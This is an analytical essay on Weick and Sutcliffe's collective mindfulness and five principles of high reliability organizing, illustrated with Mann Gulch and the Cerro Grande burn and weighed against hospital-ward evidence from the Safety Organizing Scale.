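# Weick and Sutcliffe's Collective Mindfulness and the Five Principles of High Reliability Organizing

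## Reliable organizations, sensemaking and the origin of collective mindfulness

Collective mindfulness is a group's shared capacity to notice telling details and act on them. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld introduced the idea in 1999 to explain why some organizations that do very dangerous work have so few serious accidents. Weick was an organizational psychologist who spent most of his career at the University of Michigan. Sutcliffe, his former colleague there, is a professor of business and medicine at Johns Hopkins University. Weick and Sutcliffe later turned the theory into five principles for managers of any organization.

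### The Berkeley studies and Perrow's challenge

The theory grew out of research that Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. While most research on disasters started with a disaster, they studied organizations that had every opportunity to fail and had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history of the field, Roberts names the three they chose: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The group quoted an officer who described work on a carrier by asking people to imagine San Francisco's airport with only one short runway. The runway rocks, planes take off and land at the same time, crews refuel them with the engines running, and many of the people on deck are about twenty years old.

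The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations found that they thought about their problems in much the same way. In the intensive case studies that followed, the researchers soon gave up on formal interviews and questionnaires, which work only when the person asking already knows roughly what is going on. They saw a good deal of duplication. Sailors worked in a buddy system, one watching what another did, and a carrier had about twenty different communication devices, from radios to voice-powered phones. In routine operations decisions followed the hierarchy, but when the pace rose or something went wrong, they passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Roberts acknowledges that the team studied only parts of organizations, such as flight operations, and knew little about the rest of the ship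 or the navy around it.

In 1990 Roberts offered a rough test for a high reliability organization (HRO), meaning one that runs hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than its exposure to risk would suggest. An organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. The test counts opportunities for failure as well as accidents, which matters because a plant that has gone ten years without an explosion may have had few chances to explode. But someone still has to judge which uneventful landings, for example, could have ended in catastrophe. Rochlin's criteria, published in 1993, rely less on an organization's record and more on the demands it faces. It must stay safe to be allowed to operate, it must also perform at a high level, and it cannot learn by ordinary trial and error because a single error could be catastrophic.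 By these criteria, an organization can qualify by seeking reliability, whether or not it achieves it. The field has never settled on one definition, and Roberts concedes that most researchers still choose their cases by looking for organizations they already believe to be reliable.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had meanwhile reached a much bleaker conclusion in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He sorted systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they were. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. When one station on an assembly line breaks down, the next one stops and everyone can see why, but a fault in one subsystem of a nuclear plant may show up as a misleading reading in another. In a tightly coupled system, parts depend on one another so closely that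 trouble in one spreads before people can intervene. Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, an indicator light suggested that it had closed, and operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed.

Perrow's view, which the field came to call normal accident theory, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. "Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent. Perrow also thought that no style of management could prevent these accidents. Complexity requires decentralized control, because only the people on the spot can work out a strange interaction, but tight coupling requires centralized control, because there is no time to work anything out and everyone must carry out set procedures at once. He argued that an organization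 cannot do both.

The Berkeley observations bear directly on that last step, because the carrier crews seemed to do both at different moments. This left open whether they had escaped Perrow's conclusion or had only been lucky so far. Weick, then at the University of Texas, joined the project and tried to describe exactly what the crews were doing.

### Reliability as a dynamic non-event

Weick first explained reliability in a 1987 article, *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, where he called it a "dynamic non-event". For example, when two aircraft are converging, a controller may slow one and turn the other by a few degrees so that they pass at a safe distance. The outcome is a non-event because nothing happened that anyone would investigate. It is dynamic because the controller had to make several small adjustments, and will need different ones to get the same result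 with the next pair of aircraft.

This makes reliability easy to misread. People who see the same good result every day may conclude that little is going on and that they could do without some of the staff, double-checking or talk. Cutting these would remove the adjustments that produced the result. An organization also cannot store up reliability, because a clean record shows only that people made the right corrections in the past. In the article, Weick advised organizations to match the complexity of their technology with complexity among the people who run it, chiefly through richer communication and more delegation.

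Adjustments by hundreds of people could cancel one another out. In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) tried to explain why this does not happen on a well-run flight deck. They used "collective mind" to mean a three-part pattern in the way people connect their actions, not an extra intelligence separate from the crew.

A sailor sets the arresting gear, which stops a landing jet with a steel cable across the deck, to a resistance that suits the aircraft's weight. This is the sailor's *contribution*. The sailor also carries a picture of the whole landing, in which a pilot is committed to the approach and a signal officer is talking the plane down, both relying on a setting they cannot see. Weick and Roberts called this picture *representation*. *Subordination* means shaping one's own work to what the joint task needs, and has little to do with rank. For example, the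 sailor reads the setting back and speaks up if the plane on approach does not look like the one announced. A sailor who only followed the instructions for the machine would be contributing without the other two.

Weick and Roberts took the word "heed" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom acting heedfully meant acting attentively, critically and with purpose. Their central proposition was that "as heedful interrelating and mindful comprehension increase, organizational errors decrease." They illustrated it with carrier flight operations but did not measure heed across ships and compare accident rates, so in 1993 it remained a hypothesis. They also distinguished the maturity of a group from the maturity of its collective mind, since people who have worked together for years can grow careless about how their jobs fit together.

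### Sensemaking and the Mann Gulch fire

In the same year, *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) reexamined a forest fire that killed thirteen men in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. The crew fighting the fire stopped functioning as a group within minutes. The study is a good introduction to sensemaking, the process by which people work out together what is happening as they act.

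Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed at the gulch a little after four in the afternoon. Their radio was smashed when its parachute failed to open. They met a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. The spotters in the plane had taken it for a "10:00 fire", one that a crew could surround by ten the next morning, and the men expected the same. The flames on the south side looked too intense for that. But the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat with Harrison, and one of the jumpers was taking photographs, so the men assumed the fire was not serious.

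At about 5:40 Dodge was leading the men down the north side toward the safety of the river when he saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew around and started them up a very steep slope through dry grass. Flames thirty feet high followed them at 610 feet a minute, about seven miles an hour. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he set fire to the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the burned patch.

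The idea was sound, because the main fire would have nothing left to burn there and would pass around them. None of the others joined Dodge, who survived in the ashes of his own fire. Two men, Sallee and Rumsey, reached the ridge and got through a crevice in the rock unhurt. The rest died, most within minutes.

The order made almost no sense to the crew. As far as they could see, their foreman had just lit a second fire across the only way out, and one witness recalled thinking that he had "gone nuts". The escape fire was not then a standard tactic, and Dodge himself had worked mostly in timber, where an escape fire would have failed. The noise was deafening, each man saw something different through the smoke, and many of them barely knew Dodge.

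Weick mainly argues that the crew's understanding and its organization broke down together, each making the other worse. Normally the foreman walked in front and picked the route, while the second in command walked at the back, repeated the orders and checked that everyone had understood. When Dodge went off to scout and eat, he put his deputy, William Hellman, at the head of the line. Nobody was left at the back to repeat orders, and the line stretched out. The men now had fewer people to check their impressions with, so the next order made less sense to them, and an order that makes no sense weakens the authority of whoever gives it. Dodge then told them to drop their tools. A firefighter running from a fire without tools has some reason to wonder whether he still belongs to a crew. By the time Dodge called the men into the ashes, they had stopped being a group he could lead.

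Weick called this a "cosmology episode", in which people lose their sense of what is happening and, at the same moment, their means of rebuilding it. He took from Freud the suggestion that panic follows the breakup of a group rather than causing it. He also thought it was a mistake to attribute the deaths to a bad decision, because the men had not worked out what situation they were in and so never got as far as choosing between options.

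The evidence for Weick's account is limited. He did no fieldwork at Mann Gulch and relied on *Young Men and Fire*, Norman Maclean's 1992 book about the disaster. Maclean did not bring Sallee and Rumsey back to the site until 1978, and Dodge had died five years after the fire. When Maclean checked the two survivors' memories against physical traces, they were less accurate about the minutes before the men reached safety, which are the ones that matter here, than about what came after. Weick inferred what the dead men made of the order to drop their tools. A simpler account, in which terrified men could not hear properly and thought running was safer than lying down in a fire, explains many of the same facts. Weick's account adds a reason why they had so little to fall back on. He pointed out that Sallee and Rumsey stuck together, and that Dodge went on acting as though he had a crew to save.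 This fits the theory, but there were only three survivors, and their position on the slope may have mattered as much.

The second half of *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* considers what might have held the crew together. Weick proposed skill at improvising, a wise doubt about one's own knowledge, and respectful, honest exchange with a partner. He also proposed a "virtual role system", in which each member keeps everyone's role in mind and can take over any that becomes vacant. This closely resembles representation on the flight deck. A crew member who could imagine the foreman's job might have guessed what the foreman was doing.

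Weick had stressed for years that understanding tends to follow action. In a 1988 paper on industrial crises, he borrowed Gregory Bateson's image of the explorer, who cannot know what he is facing until he faces it, and whose exploring changes what he finds. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005), in *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, gave the standard definition of sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people grasp explicitly in words and that serves as "a springboard into action". On this account, people under pressure look for a story plausible enough to act on, and accuracy comes second. This is usually efficient, but a plausible story can be wrong, as the "10:00 fire" was at Mann Gulch.

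A common criticism of sensemaking, repeated in the Psych Safety field guide's entry on the 2005 paper, is that it explains events better than it predicts them. Weick's study of Mann Gulch is open to this criticism. Other crews of near-strangers must have jumped on many fires with a thin chain of command and a mistaken first impression, and come home. Weick did not compare those jumps with Mann Gulch, so his study cannot show how often the same conditions end in collapse. *The Collapse of Sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) examines an Arizona fire that killed nineteen firefighters in 2013. It argues that the fire kept changing and provoking new responses, which cut sensemaking short. This refines the idea, but it also starts from a known disaster. The concept seems most useful as a guide to what to look for, such as silence, gaps in the line and orders without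 reasons, but it is much weaker as a forecast.

### The 1999 argument: attention stays stable while activity varies

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, combined the studies of the flight deck and the fire. They began by disputing the accepted view of reliability, which *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* traces to the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman. On this view, an organization produces dependable results by standardizing its routines and repeating them without variation.

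A routine fits the conditions its designers had in mind. If conditions shift and people keep doing the same thing, the result will change, possibly for the worse. Weick and colleagues therefore argued that in a reliable organization, activity varies while the processes of attention stay the same. No two landings on a carrier call for quite the same actions, because the weather and aircraft vary and the crew turns over, but people look for trouble, question what they see and pass it on in the same way each time. The Mann Gulch crew, by contrast, carried on with the plan for a 10:00 fire while they lost their shared understanding of events.

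Collective mindfulness was their name for what stable attention produces. They defined it as a rich awareness of discriminatory detail, meaning the details that distinguish similar situations, combined with a capacity for action. A crew that notices everything but can do nothing about it is therefore not mindful in this sense. Five processes produce collective mindfulness: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify interpretations, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and underspecification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise.

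This was also meant as a reply to Perrow, and it addresses both of his properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow had defined complex interactions partly by what operators can see and understand, which implies that complexity depends partly on the operators. A crew that pools several different views of a plant will recognize interactions that would baffle a crew with only one, so the plant is less complex for them. Coupling also depends partly on operators. They cannot slow a chemical reaction by paying attention to it, but they have more time to act if they catch a deviation before it spreads, and they can restore slack if they are allowed to interrupt the process. Weick and colleagues accordingly treated technology as something ambiguous that operators can interrupt and redirect, whereas Perrow had treated it as a structure that largely determines the outcome.

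The reply weakens Perrow's claim more than it refutes it. He could accept that mindful crews have fewer accidents and still hold that the number never falls to zero. A long record without serious accidents cannot settle the question, since both sides expect such accidents to be rare. He could add that extra checks and extra people are extra parts, which can also interact in surprising ways. The main disagreement is about crews that run the same equipment. If Perrow is right, a reactor's design fixes most of the danger and changing the people in the control room will not alter it much, whereas Weick and colleagues' view implies that two crews at identical reactors could face quite different odds of an accident.

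## How the five principles work

Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) write in the third edition of *Managing the Unexpected* that problems are easy to fix early on, when their signs are hard to detect, and become harder to fix as they become more obvious. These early signs, which are small and ambiguous, are called weak signals. Most people respond weakly to them and save their effort for strong signals, by which time the effort needed may be enormous. The five principles are a way to break this habit by responding to what a small problem could become, even if it doesn't look serious yet.

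Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations support anticipation, which means noticing trouble early. Commitment to resilience and deference to expertise support containment, which means limiting trouble and recovering from it once it has begun.

### The Cerro Grande burn

In the second edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) work through all five principles using a prescribed burn at Cerro Grande, a peak in Bandelier National Monument, New Mexico. Land managers light prescribed burns to clear fuel that could feed a worse fire. According to the *Staff Ride to the Cerro Grande Fire*, a National Wildfire Coordinating Group training guide, the main concern at the park was that a fire in the canyon below would reach the town of Los Alamos and its nuclear laboratory. The burn was supposed to make that less likely.

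On the evening of 4 May 2000, ten Park Service employees and the ten-person Black Mesa crew began a burn planned for 300 acres. Mike Powell was the burn boss, the person in charge. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, had come to observe. The crews started with a blackline, a strip of burned ground around the edge that keeps the main fire in. The inner edge of the strip would not go out, so Powell let it burn. Around midnight he sent the exhausted Black Mesa crew down the mountain with several others, which left six people to hold the fire. Soon after three in the morning he phoned the regional dispatch center in Santa Fe about a fresh crew of twenty. It arrived at eleven, after the fire had crept over the line on the east side.

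At one in the afternoon Gleason, who had taken over from Powell, declared a wildfire. The crews fell back to roads and other barriers and began burning off the ground in between. On Sunday, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove the fire into the canyons. It forced 18,000 people to leave, destroyed 235 homes, burned 48,000 acres and did about $1 billion of damage. (100 Fires Project's *Cerro Grande Fire* (2023) puts the area at 43,000 acres.)

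One of the firefighters said the Cerro Grande fire began with a one-inch band of fire creeping into fresh grass, and Weick and Sutcliffe treat this as a classic case of a small event with huge consequences. The official inquiries suggest the link was less direct. For the National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire* (2001), a board interviewed 26 witnesses. It thought the fire most plausibly escaped from the west side, where crews had lit new fire to help stop it. The board believed the creeping fire on the east mattered because it tied up the few people available and pushed managers into that strategy.

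The Fire Investigation Team's *The Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire*, finished two weeks after ignition, found that the crew's delay did not affect the escape. But the team also thought that enough extra people on Friday might have contained the fire without a wildfire declaration. The board later rejected the finding on the delay. If the board was wrong, a stronger response at three in the morning would not have saved Los Alamos, and the case is a much poorer illustration of weak signals.

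### Preoccupation with failure

In a high reliability organization, people treat a lapse as a symptom of a problem in the whole system, because several small errors may coincide. Weick and Sutcliffe's example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which initially killed three thousand people. Its causes included a missing isolation plate, broken gauges and alarms, and manuals in English that the staff could not read.

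Near misses deserve the same attention. People can easily mistake a near miss for proof that the safeguards work, instead of treating it as a sign of hidden danger and looking for the fault.

All of this depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Weick and colleagues describe a sailor on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool that could have wrecked a jet engine. The report grounded every aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation. In *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu, Weick told a similar story about the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. After a missile went out of control in testing, an engineer admitted that he might have short-circuited it, and von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The engineer turned out to be right, which spared the program an expensive redesign. A unit that rewards such honesty will also record more errors, whether or not it makes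 more.

Success is a hazard too, because a clean record makes people complacent. Weick told Coutu that wildland firefighters are most likely to be hurt or killed in their tenth year, about when they start to think they have seen it all, though he gave no figures.

At Cerro Grande, the warnings began before the burn started. Four prescribed burns nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, and the agencies managing neighboring land were nervous. The National Park Service board reported that the Santa Fe National Forest suspended prescribed burning that same day. When Powell phoned to announce the burn, the dispatcher worried that it would send the public a mixed message. Later, the inner edge would not go out, and Powell lost half the crew. He dealt with each problem in a small way. For instance, when he could not get a crew from dispatch, he called people he knew and found two who could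 come at six.

These signals are much easier to pick out now. At a 2004 workshop near the site, Tim Sexton of the USDA Forest Service said that fewer than 2 percent of the agency's prescribed burns escape (USDA Forest Service, *Managing the Unexpected in Prescribed Fire and Fire Use Operations*, 2004). By that standard, four escapes in two weeks look alarming. But plenty of burns must have a stubborn edge or a tired crew and end well, and people would soon stop listening to a burn boss who called for help every time. Weick and Sutcliffe's partial answer is for an organization to decide in advance which mistakes it most wants to avoid, so that people have some idea which oddities to investigate.

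### Reluctance to simplify

Reluctance to simplify means simplifying more slowly and deliberately, since nobody can get work done without ignoring most of what they see. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from the 2001 edition of the book, reports that staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant remind themselves that they have not yet experienced every way the plant can fail, nor worked out every way it could. Weick told Coutu that nuclear operators shutting down an air supply check for valves and pipes that someone has added since the blueprints were drawn, rather than relying on the blueprints.

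High reliability organizations also invite disagreement, through adversarial reviews and by mixing people with different backgrounds. Weick and colleagues use the term "conceptual slack" for the result, in which people consider several analyses of the same system at once. When something seems familiar, they treat that as a reason to look again. In 2003, debris struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA managers classed the event as "almost in-family", meaning roughly that they already understood it. The shuttle broke apart during reentry, and all seven crew members died.

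The simplification at Cerro Grande was a number. Planners rate each hazard of a burn, such as the slope, the fuel or nearby private land, and combine the ratings into a score for complexity. Powell rated the hazards 1, 2 or 3 when the correct scale was 1, 3 or 5. An invented burn with ten equally weighted hazards shows the effect:

| Scale | Four low hazards | Four medium hazards | Two high hazards | Total |
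|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 (wrong) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| 1-3-5 (right) | 4 | 12 | 10 | 26 |

If any total above 22 counts as highly complex, the same judgments about the same hillside produce different ratings on the two scales. The error also grows with the danger. A burn with ten low hazards scores 10 on either scale, but one with ten high hazards scores 30 on the wrong scale instead of 50. The actual total was 87, which counted as low to moderate complexity. On the correct scale it would have been 137, or moderate to high.

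Powell had copied the scale accurately from a Park Service web page. The board assumed that someone had mistyped it or that automatic numbering had changed 1, 3, 5 to 1, 2, 3 when a contractor converted the file. Five federal agencies had access to the page, and nobody had reported the error.

Weick and Sutcliffe point out that Powell was not qualified to run a highly complex burn, which also needs more people on site and on standby. They may overstate how much the wrong scale mattered. According to the board, no policy at the time tied staffing or the burn boss's qualifications to the score, although a higher score would probably have led to more people. Two burn bosses with the top qualification were on site anyway, though neither was in charge. The planners had also underrated at least one group of hazards, and nobody reviewed the ratings on the day of the burn.

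The crew had one good chance to reconsider, when they lit a small test fire before starting. But as Weick and Sutcliffe observe, signs that a burn is unwise are hard to see when twenty people are standing around ready to begin. I suspect the principle usually fails this way, with people checking only as a formality when it is already too awkward to change the plan.

### Sensitivity to operations

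Sensitivity to operations means keeping a shared, current picture of what is actually happening, rather than what was planned, so that people can make small corrections before errors pile up. Everyone needs to see the state of the work, understand it and have some idea of where it is heading. In a hospital, this often means organizing the system to support whoever is at the bedside.

According to Weick and Sutcliffe, the dispatch center at Cerro Grande refused on Friday morning to release a crew until Powell declared an escaped fire, but Powell wanted the crew to keep the fire from escaping. The Park Service believed it could call on the standby crews named in its plan whenever it needed them, while the dispatchers believed those crews became available only after an escape. The two sides also argued about who would pay, a question Gleason later said should wait ("Do the money thing later"),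 and the fire kept growing.

The board marked the facts about the calls as disputed. Powell told the board that he had tried to order a crew just after three and was told to call back in the morning. The dispatcher remembered Powell reporting on the fire's progress and saying he would place an order in the morning. The board still concluded that Powell had conveyed no sense of urgency.

It also found that Powell was the only person on the burn who knew the request had not gone through. The others assumed a new crew would be there in the morning. I think this is a better example of the principle than the argument over budgets. The people on the line were planning how to use their remaining strength around help that nobody had secured, and nobody at the dispatch center could see how few of them were left. Weick and Sutcliffe say it is unclear whether the dispatcher even knew the Black Mesa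 crew had gone.

People can also keep what they know to themselves, out of fear or because they assume it doesn't matter. Better radios or dashboards will not help much with that, so Weick and Sutcliffe tie sensitivity to operations closely to how people get along.

### Commitment to resilience

High reliability organizations make errors, but the errors do not disable them. Resilience involves keeping errors small and improvising ways to carry on. Both require people who know the system well and can learn fast, trust one another quickly, and reuse pieces of past experience. Weick and colleagues describe informal networks of knowledgeable people that form around a problem and break up once it has passed.

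Detailed plans can make it harder to respond to problems. Weick told Coutu about a nuclear plant with a training room that was an almost perfect copy of its control room. When something went wrong in the real control room, the operators sat trying to remember where they had seen the situation in training while the reactor got hotter. Weick thought a few rough guidelines would have helped them more.

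People also need to agree on how serious the situation is. In the 2015 edition, Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish normal, up-tempo and crisis modes, and say that members of a high reliability organization rarely doubt which one they are in. At Cerro Grande, the dispatchers seem to have been in normal mode on Friday morning while the crew was in a much more urgent one.

The Park Service crew had started work at seven on Thursday morning. They spent the day carrying equipment up a steep slope, each climb taking about an hour and a half, and then waited for a burn that had been delayed from afternoon to evening. By the time relief came, they had been working for nearly thirty hours, when the normal pattern is sixteen hours on and eight off.

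The board's account shows how this happened. Under the plan, Black Mesa would hold the fire overnight while the Park Service crew slept and came back for the day. When Powell sent Black Mesa down, he had to use Friday's crew on Thursday night. This was a reasonable response to exhausted people on a dangerous slope, but it left no slack. When the fire crossed the line on Friday morning, nearly everyone had to deal with it, which left the lower edge of the burn unattended.

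Al King, the park's fire manager, and the dispatch center improvised by agreeing to order a crew for a wildfire already burning on national forest land and send the crew to Cerro Grande instead. This got around the rule, but hours too late. Workarounds like this are also risky, because people who are good at them can make a crisis look normal to their superiors.

### Deference to expertise

As on the carriers, decisions about an unexpected problem should move to whoever knows most about it. Otherwise a mistake at the top can combine with mistakes lower down and become much harder to untangle. Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem at hand, from experience, because someone can do the same work for years and learn little from it. The people who could see the fire at three in the morning had that expertise, but in Weick and Sutcliffe's telling, a temporary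 dispatcher waited for a supervisor who came in at seven.

The 1999 paper called this process "underspecification of structures". *Organizing for Reliable Work* uses "willingness to organize around expertise", and Weick and Sutcliffe settled on "deference to expertise". The practice they describe is much the same, but the emphasis has shifted from the organization to how people behave. Under the original name, the organization deliberately leaves open who will decide what, so that a problem can reach the right person. The new name is far easier for a manager to understand and act on, but it also makes it easier to keep a rigid hierarchy, consult an expert now and then, and believe that this is enough. "Deference" also suggests that once people have found the expert, their own part is over.

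Weick and Sutcliffe raise this last danger themselves. Gleason broke the deadlock over the crew, took over so that Powell could sleep, and stayed in command until a full management team arrived. They think he deserved deference but may have received too much of it. Others may have assumed Gleason would catch anything wrong, watched less closely themselves, and so discounted details he had missed. Weick and Sutcliffe call this a remote possibility and do not name any such detail.

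If it did happen, it was probably during the burning along the west side on Saturday. Forecasters had warned of high westerly winds for both days of the weekend. The board found that Gleason gave sound direction on when and where to burn, but also that the timing and location of the burning contributed to the escape. A second opinion might have helped with this kind of decision.

### How the principles depend on each other, and what they cost

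A story Weick told Coutu suggests that containment can improve anticipation as well as back it up, because people notice more when they have some way of dealing with what they find. Doctors treating injured children in Boulder, Colorado, would not consider that parents might be responsible, because they had no idea what to do about it. In the 1960s, social workers who knew how to arrange protection joined their teams, and the doctors began to recognize child abuse. Similarly, a burn boss with a spare crew down the road is freer to take a stubborn patch of grass seriously.

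Conversely, anticipation is of little use without the means to respond. Powell followed the principles of anticipation when he noticed that the fire was moving faster than expected and that his crew was worn out, but he had very little to respond with. The principles can also conflict. Too much deference to one expert shuts out the other views that reluctance to simplify depends on, and collecting those views takes time that a crew in trouble may not have.

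Working this way is tiring. Managers have to give up some of the pleasure of dwelling on success and strategy, and staff have to keep hearing about what might be wrong. The Forest Service's workshop report repeats a description of reliable systems as "collective bonds among suspicious individuals", and Weick admitted to Coutu that the obsessiveness of these systems can make them unpleasant places to work.

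The spare people are harder to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a standby crew costs $20,000 per burn. A thousand burns would cost $20 million, a fiftieth of the damage at Cerro Grande, so the crews would be worth paying for if they prevented even one fire on that scale. But at Sexton's rate, more than 980 of those burns would have stayed within their lines anyway, so whoever approves the budget will mostly see crews that had nothing to do.

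## What the evidence shows

Discussions of the five principles tend to conflate three claims: that reliable organizations show the five processes, that groups showing more of them have better outcomes, and that introducing them improves outcomes. A hospital or company paying for a training program needs to know whether the third claim is true, and it could be false even if the first two are true.

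### The case studies behind the theory

The 1999 paper reinterpreted existing case studies. In the 2015 edition of their book, Weick and Sutcliffe list other explanations that researchers had offered for the same good records, including an unusual culture, training, redundancy and networks built on expertise. They describe the five processes as their attempt to draw workable principles from this material, based on a pattern that "seemed to recur". Someone else could have drawn a different list from the same studies.

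The bigger problem is that the Berkeley researchers did not match their successful organizations with similar ones that had done badly. Suppose nine out of ten reliable plants hold a daily meeting about what might go wrong. This means little unless we know how many plants that had accidents also held one. If nine out of ten of those did too, the meetings don't explain the difference in reliability.

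The 2015 edition of Weick and Sutcliffe's book opens with a failure, that of Washington Mutual, an American bank that regulators seized in September 2008. Five years earlier, its compliance staff had sampled 270 loans from its subprime lending business and judged 40 percent unacceptable because of a critical error. The bank kept pushing risky loans, and Weick and Sutcliffe find lapses in all five principles. But they already knew the bank had failed when they analyzed it. A fairer test would have people rate similar banks on the five principles without knowing which ones had failed.

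*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews a small hospital study in which Mossburg and colleagues interviewed 20 nurses from units with strong safety profiles and 21 from units with weak ones. The nurses on the stronger units more often spoke in ways that matched the five principles. But the profiles came from a staff attitude survey and hand hygiene records, so the study cannot show that patients on those units came to less harm.

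Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, objected in *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations* (2007) that researchers had never clearly defined a high reliability organization. He criticized both the original research and later attempts to identify such organizations. Without a clear definition, researchers cannot check whether these organizations share five processes. The claim can also become circular if people use the processes to decide which organizations qualify. Hopkins also criticized Perrow's competing normal accident theory, writing in *Issues in safety science* that it "fails to explain any real accident".

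The usual reply is that the theory describes ways of seeking reliability, which any group can adopt to some degree, so it doesn't need a list of high reliability organizations. This defense is reasonable and fits Weick and Sutcliffe's preference for the word "organizing". In the 2015 preface, they also concede that newer analyses show the original three organizations to have been "best of their class", and say they want to help groups outside that class improve. But the best aircraft carrier or power plant may also have better recruits, more money or more time to train. To separate the effects of the five processes from those of these advantages, researchers have to measure the processes in ordinary organizations.

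### Measuring the processes on hospital wards

*The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) introduced the best-known measure of collective mindfulness, a nine-item questionnaire on which nurses rate, from 1 to 7, how far people on their unit do certain things.

| Process | What the items cover |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Telling the incoming nurse what to look out for; identifying activities that must not go wrong |
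| Reluctance to simplify | Discussing other ways to do normal work |
| Sensitivity to operations | Knowing one another's talents; discussing who has which special skills |
| Commitment to resilience | Talking about mistakes and their lessons; discussing how the unit could have prevented an error |
| Deference to expertise | Using colleagues' particular skills to solve problems; pooling expertise in a crisis |

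The scale's nine items fit the theory loosely in places. In the theory, sensitivity to operations means having a current picture of the work, but the items for it are about who is good at what. The resilience items are about discussing errors afterwards, which seems closer to preoccupation with failure than to improvising while a problem unfolds. The nine items also statistically form a single measure, so the scale gives each unit one overall score and cannot show which of the five processes matters most.

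Vogus and Sutcliffe sent the questionnaire to 3,298 nurses at 13 Catholic hospitals in one American health system and received 1,685 replies from 125 units. They then counted the medication errors and patient falls that staff reported over the next six months in the 94 units that supplied these figures. Their model adjusted for factors including staffing, nurses' education and type of unit. The coefficients were −0.678 for medication errors and −0.629 for falls.

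In this kind of model, each extra point on the scale multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *b*, where *b* is the coefficient. A unit scoring one point higher would therefore have about 49 percent fewer reported medication errors (95 percent confidence interval 36 to 60 percent) and 47 percent fewer falls (30 to 59 percent).

These effects are large, but so is a one-point difference between units. In a second paper from the same survey period and health system, the standard deviation of unit scores was only 0.35. A unit one standard deviation above average would have about 21 percent fewer reported medication errors and 20 percent fewer falls. Those reductions would still be well worth having if what the scale measures caused them.

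The second paper, Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), covers 1,033 nurses on 78 units in ten hospitals. They found a coefficient for medication errors of −0.34, half the earlier figure, with a narrower range of units and somewhat different adjustments. They mainly studied what strengthens the link, and found it was stronger where nurses trusted their manager and where most patients were on care pathways, which are standardized treatment protocols. Among units with high safety organizing scores, those with high trust reported about one fewer error in six months, and those with wide use of pathways about three fewer, against an average of 12 per unit. The pathway result suggests that standard routines can support mindful organizing, even though the theory began as a challenge to the idea that reliability comes from repeating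 routines.

The link looks weaker outside the United States. In *Validity and reliability on three European language versions of the Safety Organizing Scale*, Ausserhofer, Schubert and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,633 nurses in 35 Swiss hospitals. For each extra point on the scale, the odds of a nurse reporting frequent medication errors were about 6 percent lower in the German version, 4 percent lower in the French and 12 percent lower in the Italian. They found no significant link with falls. These odds are not directly comparable with the American counts, and the Swiss study relied on nurses' memories of the past year. The same nurses also filled in the scale, so those who felt good about their unit may have given more favorable answers on both the scale and the 
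error questions.

Morales and colleagues list a 2016 paper by Vogus and Iacobucci that links a related set of work practices to fewer medication errors and falls. The paper is almost certainly a new analysis of the 2007 study's survey rather than an independent replication, because both have a sample of 1,685 nurses and look at the same two outcomes. The American evidence on these outcomes therefore rests largely on one health system in 2003 and 2004.

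### The trouble with counting reported errors

The number of reported errors depends on both how many mistakes people make and how willing they are to report them. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies teams and organizational learning, found that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting them. Vogus and Sutcliffe themselves cite earlier work in which reporting systems caught only 5 to 15 percent of medication errors.

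When so small a share of errors is reported, differences in reporting can outweigh differences in safety. Suppose nurses on a guarded unit make 200 errors and report 5 percent of them, while nurses on an open unit make 100 and report 15 percent. The records will show 10 errors on the guarded unit and 15 on the open one, even though nurses on the open unit made half as many errors.

Vogus and Sutcliffe's results hint at this effect. In both 2007 papers, among units with similar safety organizing scores, those whose nurses trusted the manager more reported more medication errors, by roughly 22 percent for each point of trust. Trust seems more likely to make nurses open about errors than to make them careless. Morales and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 224 pediatric nurses by Pfeifer and colleagues. Nurses who gave their workplace higher scores on the Safety Organizing Scale were more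 likely to say they would report a safety event.

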